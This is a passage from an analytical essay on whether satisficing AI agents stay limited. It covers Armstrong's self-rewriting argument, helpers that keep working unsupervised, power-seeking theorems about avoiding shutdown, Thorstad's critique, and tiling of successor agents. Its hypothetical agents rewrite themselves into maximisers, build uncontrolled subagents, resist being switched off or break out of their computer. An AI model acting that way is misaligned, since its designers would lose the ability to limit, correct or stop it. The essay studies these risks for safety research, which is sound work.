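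With a fair coin, Sally's policy can be to take the 9 if she wins, which gives an expectation of 8.5, or to refuse it, which gives 9. Only the second policy meets her target, so she adopts it and later refuses the 9. Her program is the same as before, but in this game she acts exactly as a maximiser would. In a note added to his post, Armstrong says that such satisficers, which he calls timeless, would behave as maximisers anyway in many situations.

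They would not always do so. As another reader pointed out, an updateless satisficer can still choose freely whenever several policies reach the target. Suppose the host offers a third prize of 11 paperclips to anyone who refuses the 10. Sally's policies are now worth 8.5, 9 and 9.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 11, but Sally could settle for the 10.

Choosing a policy in advance is easy with one coin toss and two prizes. But 30 yes-or-no decisions have more than a billion possible sequences of answers, and real tasks involve far more than 30 decisions. Armstrong suggests that a satisficer that isn't sure it can work out all the right policies beforehand may find becoming a maximiser a useful precaution. Any agent with limited computing power is therefore under pressure to rewrite itself after all, although a smaller change might again be enough.

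Maximisers can also have reasons to commit to later choices in advance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes one that follows causal decision theory, which judges each act only by what it causes. The agent learns that someone will copy it and then make it play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. In this game, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Before it is copied, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after it is copied, it sees no reason to do so, because it treats the copy as causally independent.

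Sally and this maximiser both gain by committing to a later choice in advance, but for different reasons. The maximiser faces an opponent whose behaviour depends on the maximiser's code, which is the kind of situation that modification-independence excludes. Nobody's behaviour on the game show depends on how Sally makes decisions. Her difficulty comes entirely from a rule that checks the target again at each decision.

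### Building a helper instead

A satisficer that can't edit its own code may still be able to write a new program or hire an existing one. Step 1 also covers this case, because it compares a world that contains a maximiser with one that contains a satisficer. It doesn't require the satisficer itself to become the maximiser.

Tyler's essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, which he dates to 2009, had already described a machine that switches off as instructed but leaves other machines and hired help working on its task. Commenting on Armstrong's post, he wrote that building a maximising helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to satisfice, and that this was more of a problem than satisficers wanting to become maximisers. The helper may carry on unsupervised once the satisficer is satisfied.

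Suppose a satisficer with a target of a million paperclips builds a helper that maximises paperclips. Once it estimates that the helper will make at least a million, it has nothing more to do. The helper's utility function doesn't include that target, so the helper keeps looking for more steel after the millionth paperclip, and the satisficer has no reason to stop it.

This version of the argument requires weaker assumptions than the original. The satisficer must be able to build or hire a helper, and must expect it to do the job without disobeying in a way that ruins the result. The helper doesn't have to be a maximiser at all. A reader gave the example of a von Neumann machine, which copies itself and could be very dangerous while following a simple routine for making paperclips. If every machine builds one copy a day, a single machine becomes more than a thousand in ten days and more than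 a billion in thirty.

Tyler gives two reasons for a machine to have helpers. They can increase its power, and they let it spread out its equipment so that an attack on its base does less damage. A threshold satisficer has these reasons only while it is short of its target, but a helper it builds during that time can still exist after the target is met.

Tyler expects his remedies to be pretty effective, though not to remove all the risk. He would put the machine into a quiet phase before it switches off, in which its utility depends on *not* doing any of the things that earned it utility before. This would give it a motive to make sure that its helpers can be told to stop. He would also have it treat the machines it builds as parts of itself and keep track of its subcontractors. These steps may well help, but each is an extra instruction that a designer has to think of and get right, since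 a target of a million paperclips doesn't include any of them.

### If the agent already expects enough

Several readers asked why a satisficer would become a maximiser if it already expected to reach its target. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. He added that if staying a satisficer were always enough, the agent would remain satisfied and never get anything done.

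This reply leaves out the work that the agent expects to do. Suppose a satisficer has not made any paperclips yet but is confident that it will bend nine pieces of wire before lunch. Its expected number of paperclips is already nine, so it can meet the target by staying a satisficer, and it will still get something done. The objection is right about agents like this, which could accept the change but don't need it. Sally needs it because she can foresee that her later choice will leave her short of the target.

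One reader thought that a satisficer would at least want to stay satisfied. It would then prefer 20 certain paperclips to a 90 per cent chance of an astronomical number, because the 20 will still be enough tomorrow. It would also have a reason not to become a maximiser, since a maximiser would take the gamble. The reply was that a satisficer, as Armstrong defines it, looks for an action that meets the target now, not one that keeps it satisfied. Both the certain 20 and the gamble meet the target.

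A designer could add a rule that the agent's expected utility must never fall below the target again. According to another reply in the discussion, the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the target. Its expected utility could fall only if it learned something new, for example by recounting its paperclips and finding only eight, and blinding itself or turning itself off would prevent that.

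### Is the argument a tautology?

A more basic complaint was that Armstrong had assumed his conclusion. According to one reader, a utility function includes all of an agent's preferences by definition, so if the agent is satisfied with nine paperclips, its utility function should reflect that. Armstrong instead used a utility function that keeps rising with every paperclip and treated the satisfaction as separate. The reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and is restrained only by laws he can exempt himself from whenever he likes, so that he would soon stop being honest.

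Armstrong answered that satisficing ordinarily means being content with a certain level even though one might prefer more, and that his model fits this meaning. He thought the rest of the dispute was about words, since satisficers in his sense will tend to become maximisers, while satisficers in the reader's sense are already maximisers with a bounded utility function. The reader accepted this.

The complaint identifies a weakness in the design, because the agent will not protect a limit it doesn't value. But the argument isn't a tautology, because a threshold satisficer doesn't pursue U the way the dishonest man pursues money. He would suspend the law whenever this made him a dollar richer. Sally has no reason to change herself if she is certain to win the toss, even though a maximiser would leave with one more paperclip. She has a reason to change only when she would otherwise miss her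 target, and finding out when that is requires a calculation.

The reader also proposed a repaired utility function, equal to the expected number of paperclips up to 9 and fixed at 9 above that. He argued that an agent with this function would be indifferent between being a satisficer and being a maximiser. That is true when both would reach 9. But before the coin toss, the function assigns 8.5 to staying a satisficer and 9 to becoming a maximiser, so the agent prefers to change. The repair fails because it caps the average instead of each outcome.

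### Which agents the argument reaches

An agent has a reason of its own to become a maximiser of U if all of the following are true:

- It accepts an option when the expected value of U reaches a fixed target.
- It applies this test afresh at each decision and can't bind its later choices in any other way.
- It can rewrite itself, and the world will not punish it for being a maximiser.
- It expects that its own later choices would leave it below the target, and that a maximiser's choices would not.

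If only the last condition fails, the change is still acceptable to the agent, as is anything else that reaches the target. Other designs behave differently in the game show. In the table, the coin is fair and the capped maximiser values no outcome at more than 9.

| Agent | Expected score if it stays as it is | Expected score if it becomes a plain maximiser | Reason to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
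| Threshold satisficer, target 9, deciding offer by offer | 8.5 | 9 | Yes |
| Threshold satisficer, target 9, choosing a policy in advance | 9 | 9 | No |
| Capped maximiser, cap 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | No |
| Band satisficer, 8 to 11, deciding offer by offer | 8.5 | 9 | No |

The capped maximiser gains nothing from the change because it values the prize of 10 at only 9. In other situations, the change would make it worse off, because a plain maximiser would take gambles for a million paperclips that a capped maximiser turns down.

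The band satisficer has no need to change either, since both of its expectations lie within the band. If a maximiser could make a million paperclips instead of ten, the band satisficer would have a reason to refuse, because the expected number would be far above its upper bound. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* makes this point about satisficers with two bounds in general.

One reader argued that an agent with several targets wouldn't become a maximiser, because maximising one thing could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. For example, if an agent wants at least 9 expected paperclips and at least 9 expected staples, turning itself into a paperclip maximiser could leave it without any staples. The reply was that the agent can combine the targets into one by measuring how far each quantity is above its target and taking the smaller figure. It could then become a maximiser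 of this combined measure.

The combined measure is stricter than the two original targets. Suppose both targets are 9, and a coin toss produces either 20 paperclips and no staples, or 20 staples and no paperclips. The agent expects 10 of each, so it meets both targets. But whichever way the coin lands, one quantity is 9 below its target, so the combined score is −9. A maximiser of the combined measure might therefore reject some plans that the original agent would accept. But if it can achieve an expected score of zero or more, it meets both targets, so having several targets doesn't exempt an agent from the argument.

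The argument about rewriting doesn't apply to a capped maximiser, but Tyler's argument does. Suppose a capped maximiser has a 99 per cent chance of making nine paperclips by itself, and a paperclip-maximising helper would have a 99.9 per cent chance of making at least nine. The capped maximiser's expected score is 8.91 if it does the work itself and 8.991 if it builds the helper, so it builds the helper. Any paperclips the helper makes after the ninth don't affect this score.

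## Does a satisficer prefer the maximiser, or merely accept it?

A threshold satisficer that already expects to reach its target does not need to become a maximiser, but its definition allows it to. Sally needed to become one on the game show because her own later choice would have left her short of her target. In an easier task, many plans reach the target, and only some of them involve a maximiser. By 2015, Armstrong had concluded that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined, whether or not they want to become maximisers.

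### One button and many plans

In Armstrong's example, an agent can press a button one minute from now to make a single paperclip. Its utility is the square of the number of paperclips, so one paperclip is worth 1. The agent's target is an expected utility of 0.5, so pressing the button is enough to meet it.

The agent still has a spare minute. It could turn itself into a maximiser of U, which would press the button and then look for ways to make more paperclips. It could rewrite itself as a program that only presses the button. It could also break out of its computer, send a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All three plans produce a paperclip, so a threshold satisficer may adopt any of them.

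A satisficer doesn't have to choose a maximiser of U. Armstrong observes that for almost any other utility function V, either a maximiser of V or a maximiser of −V would press the button. Suppose V measures how quiet the room is, and the button clicks. A maximiser of quiet would leave the button alone, but a maximiser of noise would press it, so the satisficer could become a noise maximiser and still reach its target. A satisficer that already expects to succeed therefore has many acceptable successors and no particular reason to prefer the maximiser of U.

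An agent prefers one plan to another only if the difference between them matters to it. The expected utility is 1 for pressing the button and might be 10²⁰ for becoming a maximiser of U. The satisficer's rule classes both simply as acceptable, so in this example the satisficer accepts becoming a maximiser but doesn't prefer it.

But the difference matters a great deal to the designer. Armstrong gave his agent a utility function that adds an exponential bonus after 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips and starts to count human frowns after 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Mistakes in this part of the function do no harm if the agent presses the button once, because it never gets near these numbers, but a maximiser of U would try to reach them.

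One reader asked why the agent would do something so elaborate if it gained no utility from it. A worker who is paid to make paperclips but would rather be at the pub makes just enough to keep the job. Unlike the worker, the agent with the button has nothing else to do with its time, so although it has no reason to send out a subagent, it has no reason not to either.

This makes a satisficer hard to predict. Anyone who knows a maximiser's utility function and its options can usually work out what it will do, but predicting a satisficer also requires knowing how its program searches.

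### What breaks the tie

A running program has to choose somehow, so every working satisficer has a tie-breaker, whether or not anyone designed it. Simon's house seller breaks ties by the order in which offers arrive. A program might instead choose the simplest acceptable plan, the one that takes the least effort, or one at random.

Choosing the simplest plan works well for the button. Every other plan on Armstrong's list involves pressing the button and doing something else as well, so the shortest plan is just to press it. For a harder task, the shortest plan may be to become a maximiser. A complete plan for making a billion paperclips has to cover mines, factories and transport, whereas a plan to replace the agent's stopping rule and run the result may take only a few lines. Armstrong's 2011 argument relied on this contrast. An agent that favours short plans will therefore tend to do easy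 jobs itself and become a maximiser for the hard ones, where a maximiser could do the most damage.

The result of a random choice depends on what the program treats as a separate plan. Suppose its list has one entry for pressing the button and 999 entries for different subagents it could build first. A random draw picks a subagent 99.9 per cent of the time. If the programmer merges the 999 subagents into one entry, the figure falls to 50 per cent, although the agent can do the same things as before.

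Effort comes closest to what people usually have in mind. In the discussion below *Defining a limited satisficer*, the reader who wanted an agent to try the curtains before a satellite called such an agent "well-behaved". Its proposals come in ascending order of a measure *n*, which combines effort with harm to others. A mission to destroy the sun would come so late that the agent would almost certainly never reach it. If the order is exact, the agent solves this problem:

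minimise n(x), subject to U(x) > t

Here *x* is a plan and *t* is the target. The agent satisfices on U but optimises on *n*, so the tie-breaker reintroduces an optimiser. The agent also has to sort every plan by *n* before it starts, so it loses the main advantage of satisficing, which is being able to stop early. The reader therefore settled for proposals that *generally* increase in effort. This takes less computation, but a harmful plan that turns up early by mistake may be the first to reach the target.

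The measure has to put effort and harm on one scale, so the agent can compare a harmless plan that uses a lot of electricity with a lethal plan that uses very little. Like a penalty on energy, it also has to cover whatever the agent builds or becomes. Suppose that bending nine pieces of wire takes a satisficer 9 units of effort, while changing its own stopping rule takes 1 unit but produces a maximiser that uses a million. Becoming a maximiser comes before bending the wire in the order if *n* includes only the effort of making the change, but after it if *n* includes everything that follows.

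Counting everything that follows from the rewrite is difficult because the satisficer would have to predict what the maximiser will do. The rewrite was appealing largely because the satisficer could accept it without making that prediction. A cautious designer could put every plan of unknown effort at the end of the list. That would probably keep the satisficer from choosing the rewrite, but it is another rule that doesn't follow from the target.

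Another reader noticed that effort-ordered search assumes that disturbing the world takes effort. If it takes hardly any, the ordering gives little protection unless *n* measures the disturbance directly. The reader compared this to choosing a ten-dimensional shape by the size of its shadow on a flat surface. The shadow depends on only two dimensions, so the shape can vary widely in the other eight. Accepting any shadow close to the largest leaves even more room for variation. Similarly, a paperclip target leaves everything except paperclips free to vary.

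Even a perfect order has no fixed stopping point, because the agent goes down the list until something works. On a bright day it opens the curtains. If somebody keeps covering the window, it moves on to stronger measures. One reader told Armstrong that a satisficer would use everything it has to stop an opponent who wants to lower U. Armstrong replied that this is the behaviour he wanted to avoid. People usually consider what they can achieve and how hard it will be before they set a threshold, and he wanted the agent to do the same, lowering its target when reaching it became too disruptive.

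### Choosing at random among outcomes

A random tie-breaker is the easiest to analyse mathematically. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended an earlier theorem about maximisers to a wide range of other agents, including a satisficer that gives every acceptable outcome the same chance. If X is some set of outcomes, the probability that this satisficer picks a member of X is:

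P(X) = (number of acceptable outcomes in X) / (number of acceptable outcomes)

An outcome is acceptable if its expected utility is at least *t*. If no outcome is acceptable, the formula assigns a probability of 0.

Suppose a robot can end up with a banana, an apple or a cherry. The cherry stands for an outcome the robot can reach without gaining power, such as being switched off. The banana and the apple stand for outcomes it can reach only by staying on. The fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible assignments. The table shows the robot's chance of picking the cherry under each one.

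| Banana | Apple | Cherry | Target 8 | Target 3 | Target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a target of 8, only the fruit worth 10 is acceptable, so the robot behaves like a maximiser. Four assignments favour the pair of banana and apple, and two favour the cherry. With a target of 3, two fruits are acceptable. Two assignments favour the pair, and the other four are ties because the robot is equally likely to pick the cherry or a fruit from the pair. With a target of 0, every fruit is acceptable, and all six assignments favour the pair.

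An undemanding target makes the robot no less inclined to stay on, because the average chance of the cherry is one third in every column. Lowering the target gives the utility function less influence over the choice and the random draw more. The draw is more likely to pick from the larger set because that set has more members.

For a particular robot, a lower target can make matters worse. Suppose the designers want the robot to let people switch it off, and they succeed in giving the cherry a value of 10. With a target of 8, the robot always chooses the cherry. If the designers then lower the target to 3 as an extra precaution, it chooses the cherry only half the time, and with a target of 0, only a third of the time. Lowering the target from 8 to 0 makes the robot more likely to choose the cherry only if the designers got the values wrong and made another fruit worth more.

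### The permutation argument

The proof uses two facts about the satisficer, so it doesn't require a table for every case. First, the satisficer's choice doesn't depend on the names of the outcomes. If the cherry and the apple swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Second, the satisficer is at least as likely to pick something from a set as to pick any one member of it.

If an assignment favours the cherry over the pair, swapping the utilities of the cherry and the apple produces an assignment that favours the pair. The apple now has the cherry's old chance, so the pair has at least that chance, while the cherry has only the apple's old chance, which was smaller. Swapping the cherry's utility with the banana's has the same effect. Each assignment that favours the cherry thus leads to two that favour the pair, and different starting assignments never lead to the same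 one, so at least twice as many assignments favour the pair.

The general theorem concerns a small set of outcomes, A, and a larger set, B, that contains *n* copies of A. Roughly, a copy results from exchanging the labels of some outcomes in A, where the exchanges must only shuffle the agent's options. Among all the ways of reassigning any utility function's values to the outcomes, those that make the satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the reverse by at least *n* to one. If being off is one outcome and staying on makes a thousand others available, the ratio is at least a thousand to one.

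The copies matter because having more options isn't enough. Suppose the robot can take a cherry for certain or enter one of two raffles. One raffle has a 70 per cent chance of a banana and a 30 per cent chance of an apple, and the other has these chances reversed. The three fruits are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, and the target is 8. Whenever the cherry is worth 10 or 9, neither raffle has an expected value above 7, so the cherry is the only acceptable option. Four of the six possible assignments therefore favour the cherry, and only two favour the raffles. The theorem doesn't apply because neither raffle is a copy of a certain cherry.

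Turner and Tadepalli call an agent *retargetable* if swapping the values it works from can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Maximisers and minimisers are retargetable. So is any other agent whose choices depend only on expected utilities, including the band satisficer and an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a uniform list.

Effort-ordered search is different because it also uses information about the outcomes themselves. Suppose the robot always considers the cherry first, then the banana, then the apple, and takes the first acceptable fruit. Swapping the utilities of the cherry and the apple no longer swaps their chances of being chosen, because the cherry still comes first. The next table compares the two tie-breakers over the same six assignments.

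| Target | Random choice: favour the pair / favour the cherry / tie | Cherry considered first: take one of the pair / take the cherry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| 3 | 2 / 0 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 6 |

Lowering the target now makes the robot more likely to let people switch it off, as designers hoped. With a target of 0, it always lets them. With a target of 8, the order makes no difference, because only one fruit is acceptable. The restraint depends on both the order and the low target, because a robot with a target of 0 that considered the banana first would take it every time.

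This restraint makes the robot less useful, because a robot that always takes the cherry can't help someone who wants an apple. Turner and Tadepalli point out that people value learning algorithms they can direct towards many different tasks, which is the flexibility the theorem requires. They suggest that more capable algorithms will therefore be more retargetable.

### What the theorem leaves open

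Choosing an outcome at random differs from behaving at random. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who pushes the joystick at random soon runs into a ghost and dies. A program that picks a final outcome at random and then steers towards it will usually have to avoid the ghost first, because it can reach most outcomes only by surviving. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination; their satisficer does the latter, and is competent enough to arrive.

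Less competent agents may not show the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. An early learning algorithm called DQN could not get out of the first room whatever rewards it was given, so it was not retargetable towards the other rooms. An algorithm that can explore the next few rooms may leave the first one to get a sword if the designers swap the sword's reward with the key's.

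The theorem also assumes a set of utility functions that is closed under the exchanges it uses, so if an assignment of values is in the set, its reassigned versions must be too. Real designers don't choose from such a set. They tend to write functions that depend smoothly on a few quantities, and they would never seriously consider most reassignments. Suppose they will use only the two assignments that make the cherry worth 10. With a target of 8, the robot then takes the cherry every time, regardless of what it would do under most of the six assignments. Turner has acknowledged that his results leave out how people express utility functions in practice.

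Gaining power also differs from becoming a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli say that an agent seeks power when it moves to a position from which it could do well, on average, across a wide range of goals. Such positions usually leave many outcomes open. A maximiser of U may pass through them, but it doesn't leave the final outcome open. In the fruit example, it always ends up with the fruit worth 10.

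The counting argument favours building a maximiser only if building one leads to a larger set of acceptable outcomes than not building one. This might be true if the satisficer could choose the new agent's goal, since it could then build a maximiser for almost any outcome it liked. But that would be a reason to build *some* maximiser, and the maximiser of U would be just one of very many. The theorem therefore supports Armstrong's 2015 point, that a satisficer might do almost anything, more than it supports his 2011 title.

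### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind show much about the danger from AI. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists Turner and Tadepalli's work among results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The argument for catastrophe requires the stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to have proved this. They call the idea that such agents would take power from humanity speculation, and say their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

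Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. If every good utility function has many bad rearrangements, designers should use some judgement, which they presumably would anyway. Someone who thinks the designers' judgement will fail has to argue for that separately.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the criticism using the 2021 theorem about maximisers by Turner and four colleagues. He expects many of his remarks to apply to its extensions too. In one thought experiment, he replaces the single state of being shut down with Dreamland, a network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most assignments of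 values favour going there.

Thorstad thinks this presents defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states of Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly, then we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid being shut down.

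The first alternative is correct for the satisficer that picks outcomes at random. Suppose the designers replace the single cherry with 98 varieties of cherry, each counted as a separate outcome. With a target of 0, the robot picks a cherry 98 per cent of the time instead of one third of the time. This remedy works only if the designers control what the program counts as an outcome. An agent that builds its own picture of the world may not list 98 kinds of cherry, or may list a billion kinds of banana.

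Thorstad's other main objection in the 2026 paper is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The theorem might still matter if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values and was lucky not to. Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it is not plausible that he could easily have had those values. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her, at −150 and −500, doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal, even though 18 of the 24 possible arrangements then put some crime at the top, compared with one of two before.

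This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Counting arrangements gives a probability only if the arrangements are about equally likely, and neither upbringing nor engineering makes them so. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training would still learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. The theorem doesn't address training, so it can't show whether he is right.

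But the objection is less reassuring about a satisficer than about a maximiser, because a satisficer can misbehave even with the values its designers intended. The robot that values the cherry most still chooses something else two thirds of the time when its target is 0, even though its values haven't been rearranged. Good values help a satisficer only if they put the harmful plans below the target. Thorstad's own values do this, since any target above −100 rules out robbery. But counting paperclips doesn't rule out harmful plans, because ten paperclips are worth the same however the agent gets them.

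### What Turner has said since

Turner has become critical of how people use his earlier results. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about optimal agents, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a very unrealistic picture of reward in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by scoring its behaviour. The post treats the reward function as the system's goal, but Turner now thinks that reward changes the system during training and that the trained system need not care about reward at all.

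In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that AI alignment research is partly based on confused ideas, and that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. The essay mainly criticises a different counting argument, which concludes that trained systems are likely to feign good behaviour.

Turner has been less harsh about the 2022 paper. In a 2023 note he said that it moved away from optimal agents and treated reward more realistically, and when he announced the paper he called it informative about agents that decide by how many diamonds or paperclips will result. The threshold satisficer fits that description, because its utility function is part of its program by definition. Turner's change of mind therefore doesn't change the fruit table, though it does bear on whether training would ever produce an agent that chooses this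 way.

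## Would a satisficer's successors stay satisficers?

A program that can rewrite itself once can usually do it again, and any program it writes may write others. Anyone relying on a threshold satisficer to stay limited is therefore also relying on every agent that descends from it. The limit lasts only if each agent passes it on, and that depends on which successors a satisficer will approve.

### Approving a copy and insisting on one

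LessWrong's reference entry *reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if it will build only successors that think similarly in that regard. Reflective consistency is weaker, because a reflectively consistent agent can approve a successor like itself but may also approve others.

An agent that maximises paperclips is ordinarily stable. It rejects a successor that wants staples because it expects that successor to make fewer paperclips. The causal decision theorist that faced a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy is not even consistent. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, such an agent approves only designs that are not causal decision theorists when it has the chance to rewrite itself.

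Arbital's *Other-izing* places the satisficer between these two, as consistent but not stable. A satisficer with target *t* approves a successor if

E[U | successor] ≥ t

Another satisficer may pass this test, but so does any maximiser that the agent expects to reach *t*. The first step of Armstrong's argument makes the connection tighter:

E[U | maximiser of U] ≥ E[U | satisficer of U] ≥ t

So whenever a satisficer has grounds to approve a copy of itself, it also has grounds to approve a maximiser of U. The reverse isn't true, since before the coin toss Sally could approve a maximiser but not another satisficer. This explains why Arbital describes satisficers as reflectively consistent while Armstrong says they aren't even that. They are consistent on tasks that leave a copy enough room to reach the target, but not on tasks like the game show.

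An agent's interest in preserving its own goal does not necessarily protect the limit. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists goal preservation among the aims that many agents would share, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it. But the satisficer's stopping rule is not part of U, so an agent can preserve U perfectly and drop the rule. A satisficer also has reason to preserve U only as far as its target requires. The agent with the button, for example, could reach its target by becoming a maximiser of noise.

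### Agents that tile

Researchers call the formal study of such lines of successors "tiling". In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky compares the repeating tiles that cover a plane with agents that build very similar successors. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff modelled agents that take an action only if they can prove that it meets their criterion. An agent like this is a kind of satisficer if it accepts any action with that proof.

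Suppose a satisficer acts only when it has proved that an action meets its criterion, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions, because the successor will meet situations that the parent has not worked through. It has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever it has proved is true, and that its actions will therefore meet the criterion. The parent can't establish the second step. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. The parent could still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

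The difficulty in this early work was getting an agent to approve a copy of itself at all. Getting it to reject every other successor is a further problem, because the parent would accept a maximiser as readily as a copy if it could prove that the maximiser would meet its criterion.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use expected utility instead of proof. They credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. By their definitions, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it can, and a set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later ones.

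Their simplest theorem concerns an updateless maximiser that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, they construct a second policy that includes none but looks the same from outside. For example, instead of altering its circuits, a robot could pretend to work on them with a soldering iron and then behave exactly as the altered robot would have. If the world responds only to behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself.

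Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has planned everything in advance has no need to trust a later self. A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time without knowing what its other responses will be, and it may have good reason to change. Suppose someone offers it a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, and offers them again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it gives probability *p* to its other choice being green, the expected value of pressing green is 10*p* dollars and that of pressing red is 5(1 − *p*). When *p* is below a third, it presses red, probably both times, and gets $5 less than if it had committed to green.

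Demski and colleagues prove that this second agent also has no strict preference for modifying itself if it faces no coordination problems like the buttons. The proof also makes the strong assumptions that each modification can change only one response and that the agent knows how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present all the results as sketches.

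These theorems concern maximisers, and applying their test to satisficers would show very little. A maximiser with no strict preference for change will accept a change only if it ties for best. A threshold satisficer that finds staying as it is acceptable has no strict preference for anything else, so it passes the test even though it may still choose a maximiser as its successor. To guarantee that the limit lasts, a theorem would have to show that the satisficer *rejects* maximisers, but by definition a satisficer accepts any successor it expects to reach the target.

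### Accepting only improvements

Arbital describes another rule, called meliorizing, in which an agent replaces its current policy only with one of higher expected utility. An agent with limited computing power could follow this rule because it compares two policies at a time, whereas a true maximiser would have to evaluate every possible action.

The rule also avoids a kind of waste that satisficing allows. Suppose a satisficer has a target of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98. It would be equally willing to follow that policy with 97 per cent probability and otherwise do something worthless, because 0.97 × 0.98 is just above 0.95. Arbital remarks that people would be fairly disturbed to find an otherwise well-behaved AI doing this.

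A meliorizer can approve a better meliorizer, so it is reflectively consistent, but a maximiser may be better still. Suppose a satisficer has a target of 9, a meliorizer's current policy is worth 10, and four successors are available.

| Successor | Expected utility | Satisficer, target 9 | Meliorizer, now at 10 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | 8 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
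| Careless satisficer | 9.5 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Improved meliorizer | 11 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Maximiser | 12 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The maximiser is the only successor that all three agents accept. A satisficer's line could move down to 9.5 or up to 12, depending on which successor the search finds first. A meliorizer's line moves only upwards, because each change it accepts raises the standard for the next. Requiring improvement therefore rules out the careless successor but not the maximiser.

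Arbital calls the search for a better rule the "other-izer" problem. The rule must differ from maximising, satisficing and meliorizing, and an agent with limited computing power must be able to follow it. It must also be reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable, and something people would be content to see in an AI that does limited tasks. Arbital's article on mild optimisation adds that mildness should ideally be adjustable and persist across successors, so that an agent could build another with the same setting but not one that optimises harder.

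A limit on effort does not meet these conditions by itself. Arbital notes that even a clever person who dislikes work may eventually build a machine to do it, because building the machine takes only a bounded amount of effort. The problem also arises within a single program, as with the routine that improves memory use as far as possible. Many steps in a program's thinking involve choosing from a ranked list, and taking the top entry is as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital concludes that apparent mildness guarantees nothing unless the agent thinks only with fixed, known algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

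### A toy chain

Suppose, for illustration, that each agent in a line builds one successor, that a satisficer has a 5 per cent chance of building a maximiser, and that maximisers build only maximisers. The chance that the line is still satisficing after *n* generations is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Generations | Still satisficing, if the chance of choosing a maximiser is 1% | Still satisficing, if it is 5% |
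|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

The decline to zero depends on the assumption that no maximiser ever builds a satisficer. If maximisers did so 1 per cent of the time, a line with the 5 per cent risk would eventually settle at about one generation in six satisficing. Maximisers might have a reason to do this. Everitt, Lea and Hutter note that an agent could gain by changing its goals when other agents respond to them. For example, it could get better deals by becoming an agent that always honours contracts.

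Another assumption is that each generation takes a fresh 5 per cent risk. But a satisficer that searches the same list in the same order makes the same choice every time, so if it copies itself once, every later generation will do the same in the same circumstances. The 5 per cent might then describe our uncertainty about which program we have built, and the chance that the line is still satisficing after 20 generations would be 95 per cent. On these figures, the chance for a real line is probably between 36 and 95 per cent, because circumstances change and a new task may bring a maximiser to the front of the list.

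Subagents increase the risk because one agent can build several. If every agent builds two, five generations contain 62 new agents. If each new agent independently has a 95 per cent chance of being a satisficer, the chance that all of them are is 0.95⁶², or about 4 per cent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter warn that subagents with subagents of their own may spread like a disease.

### Why a copy may be the likelier choice

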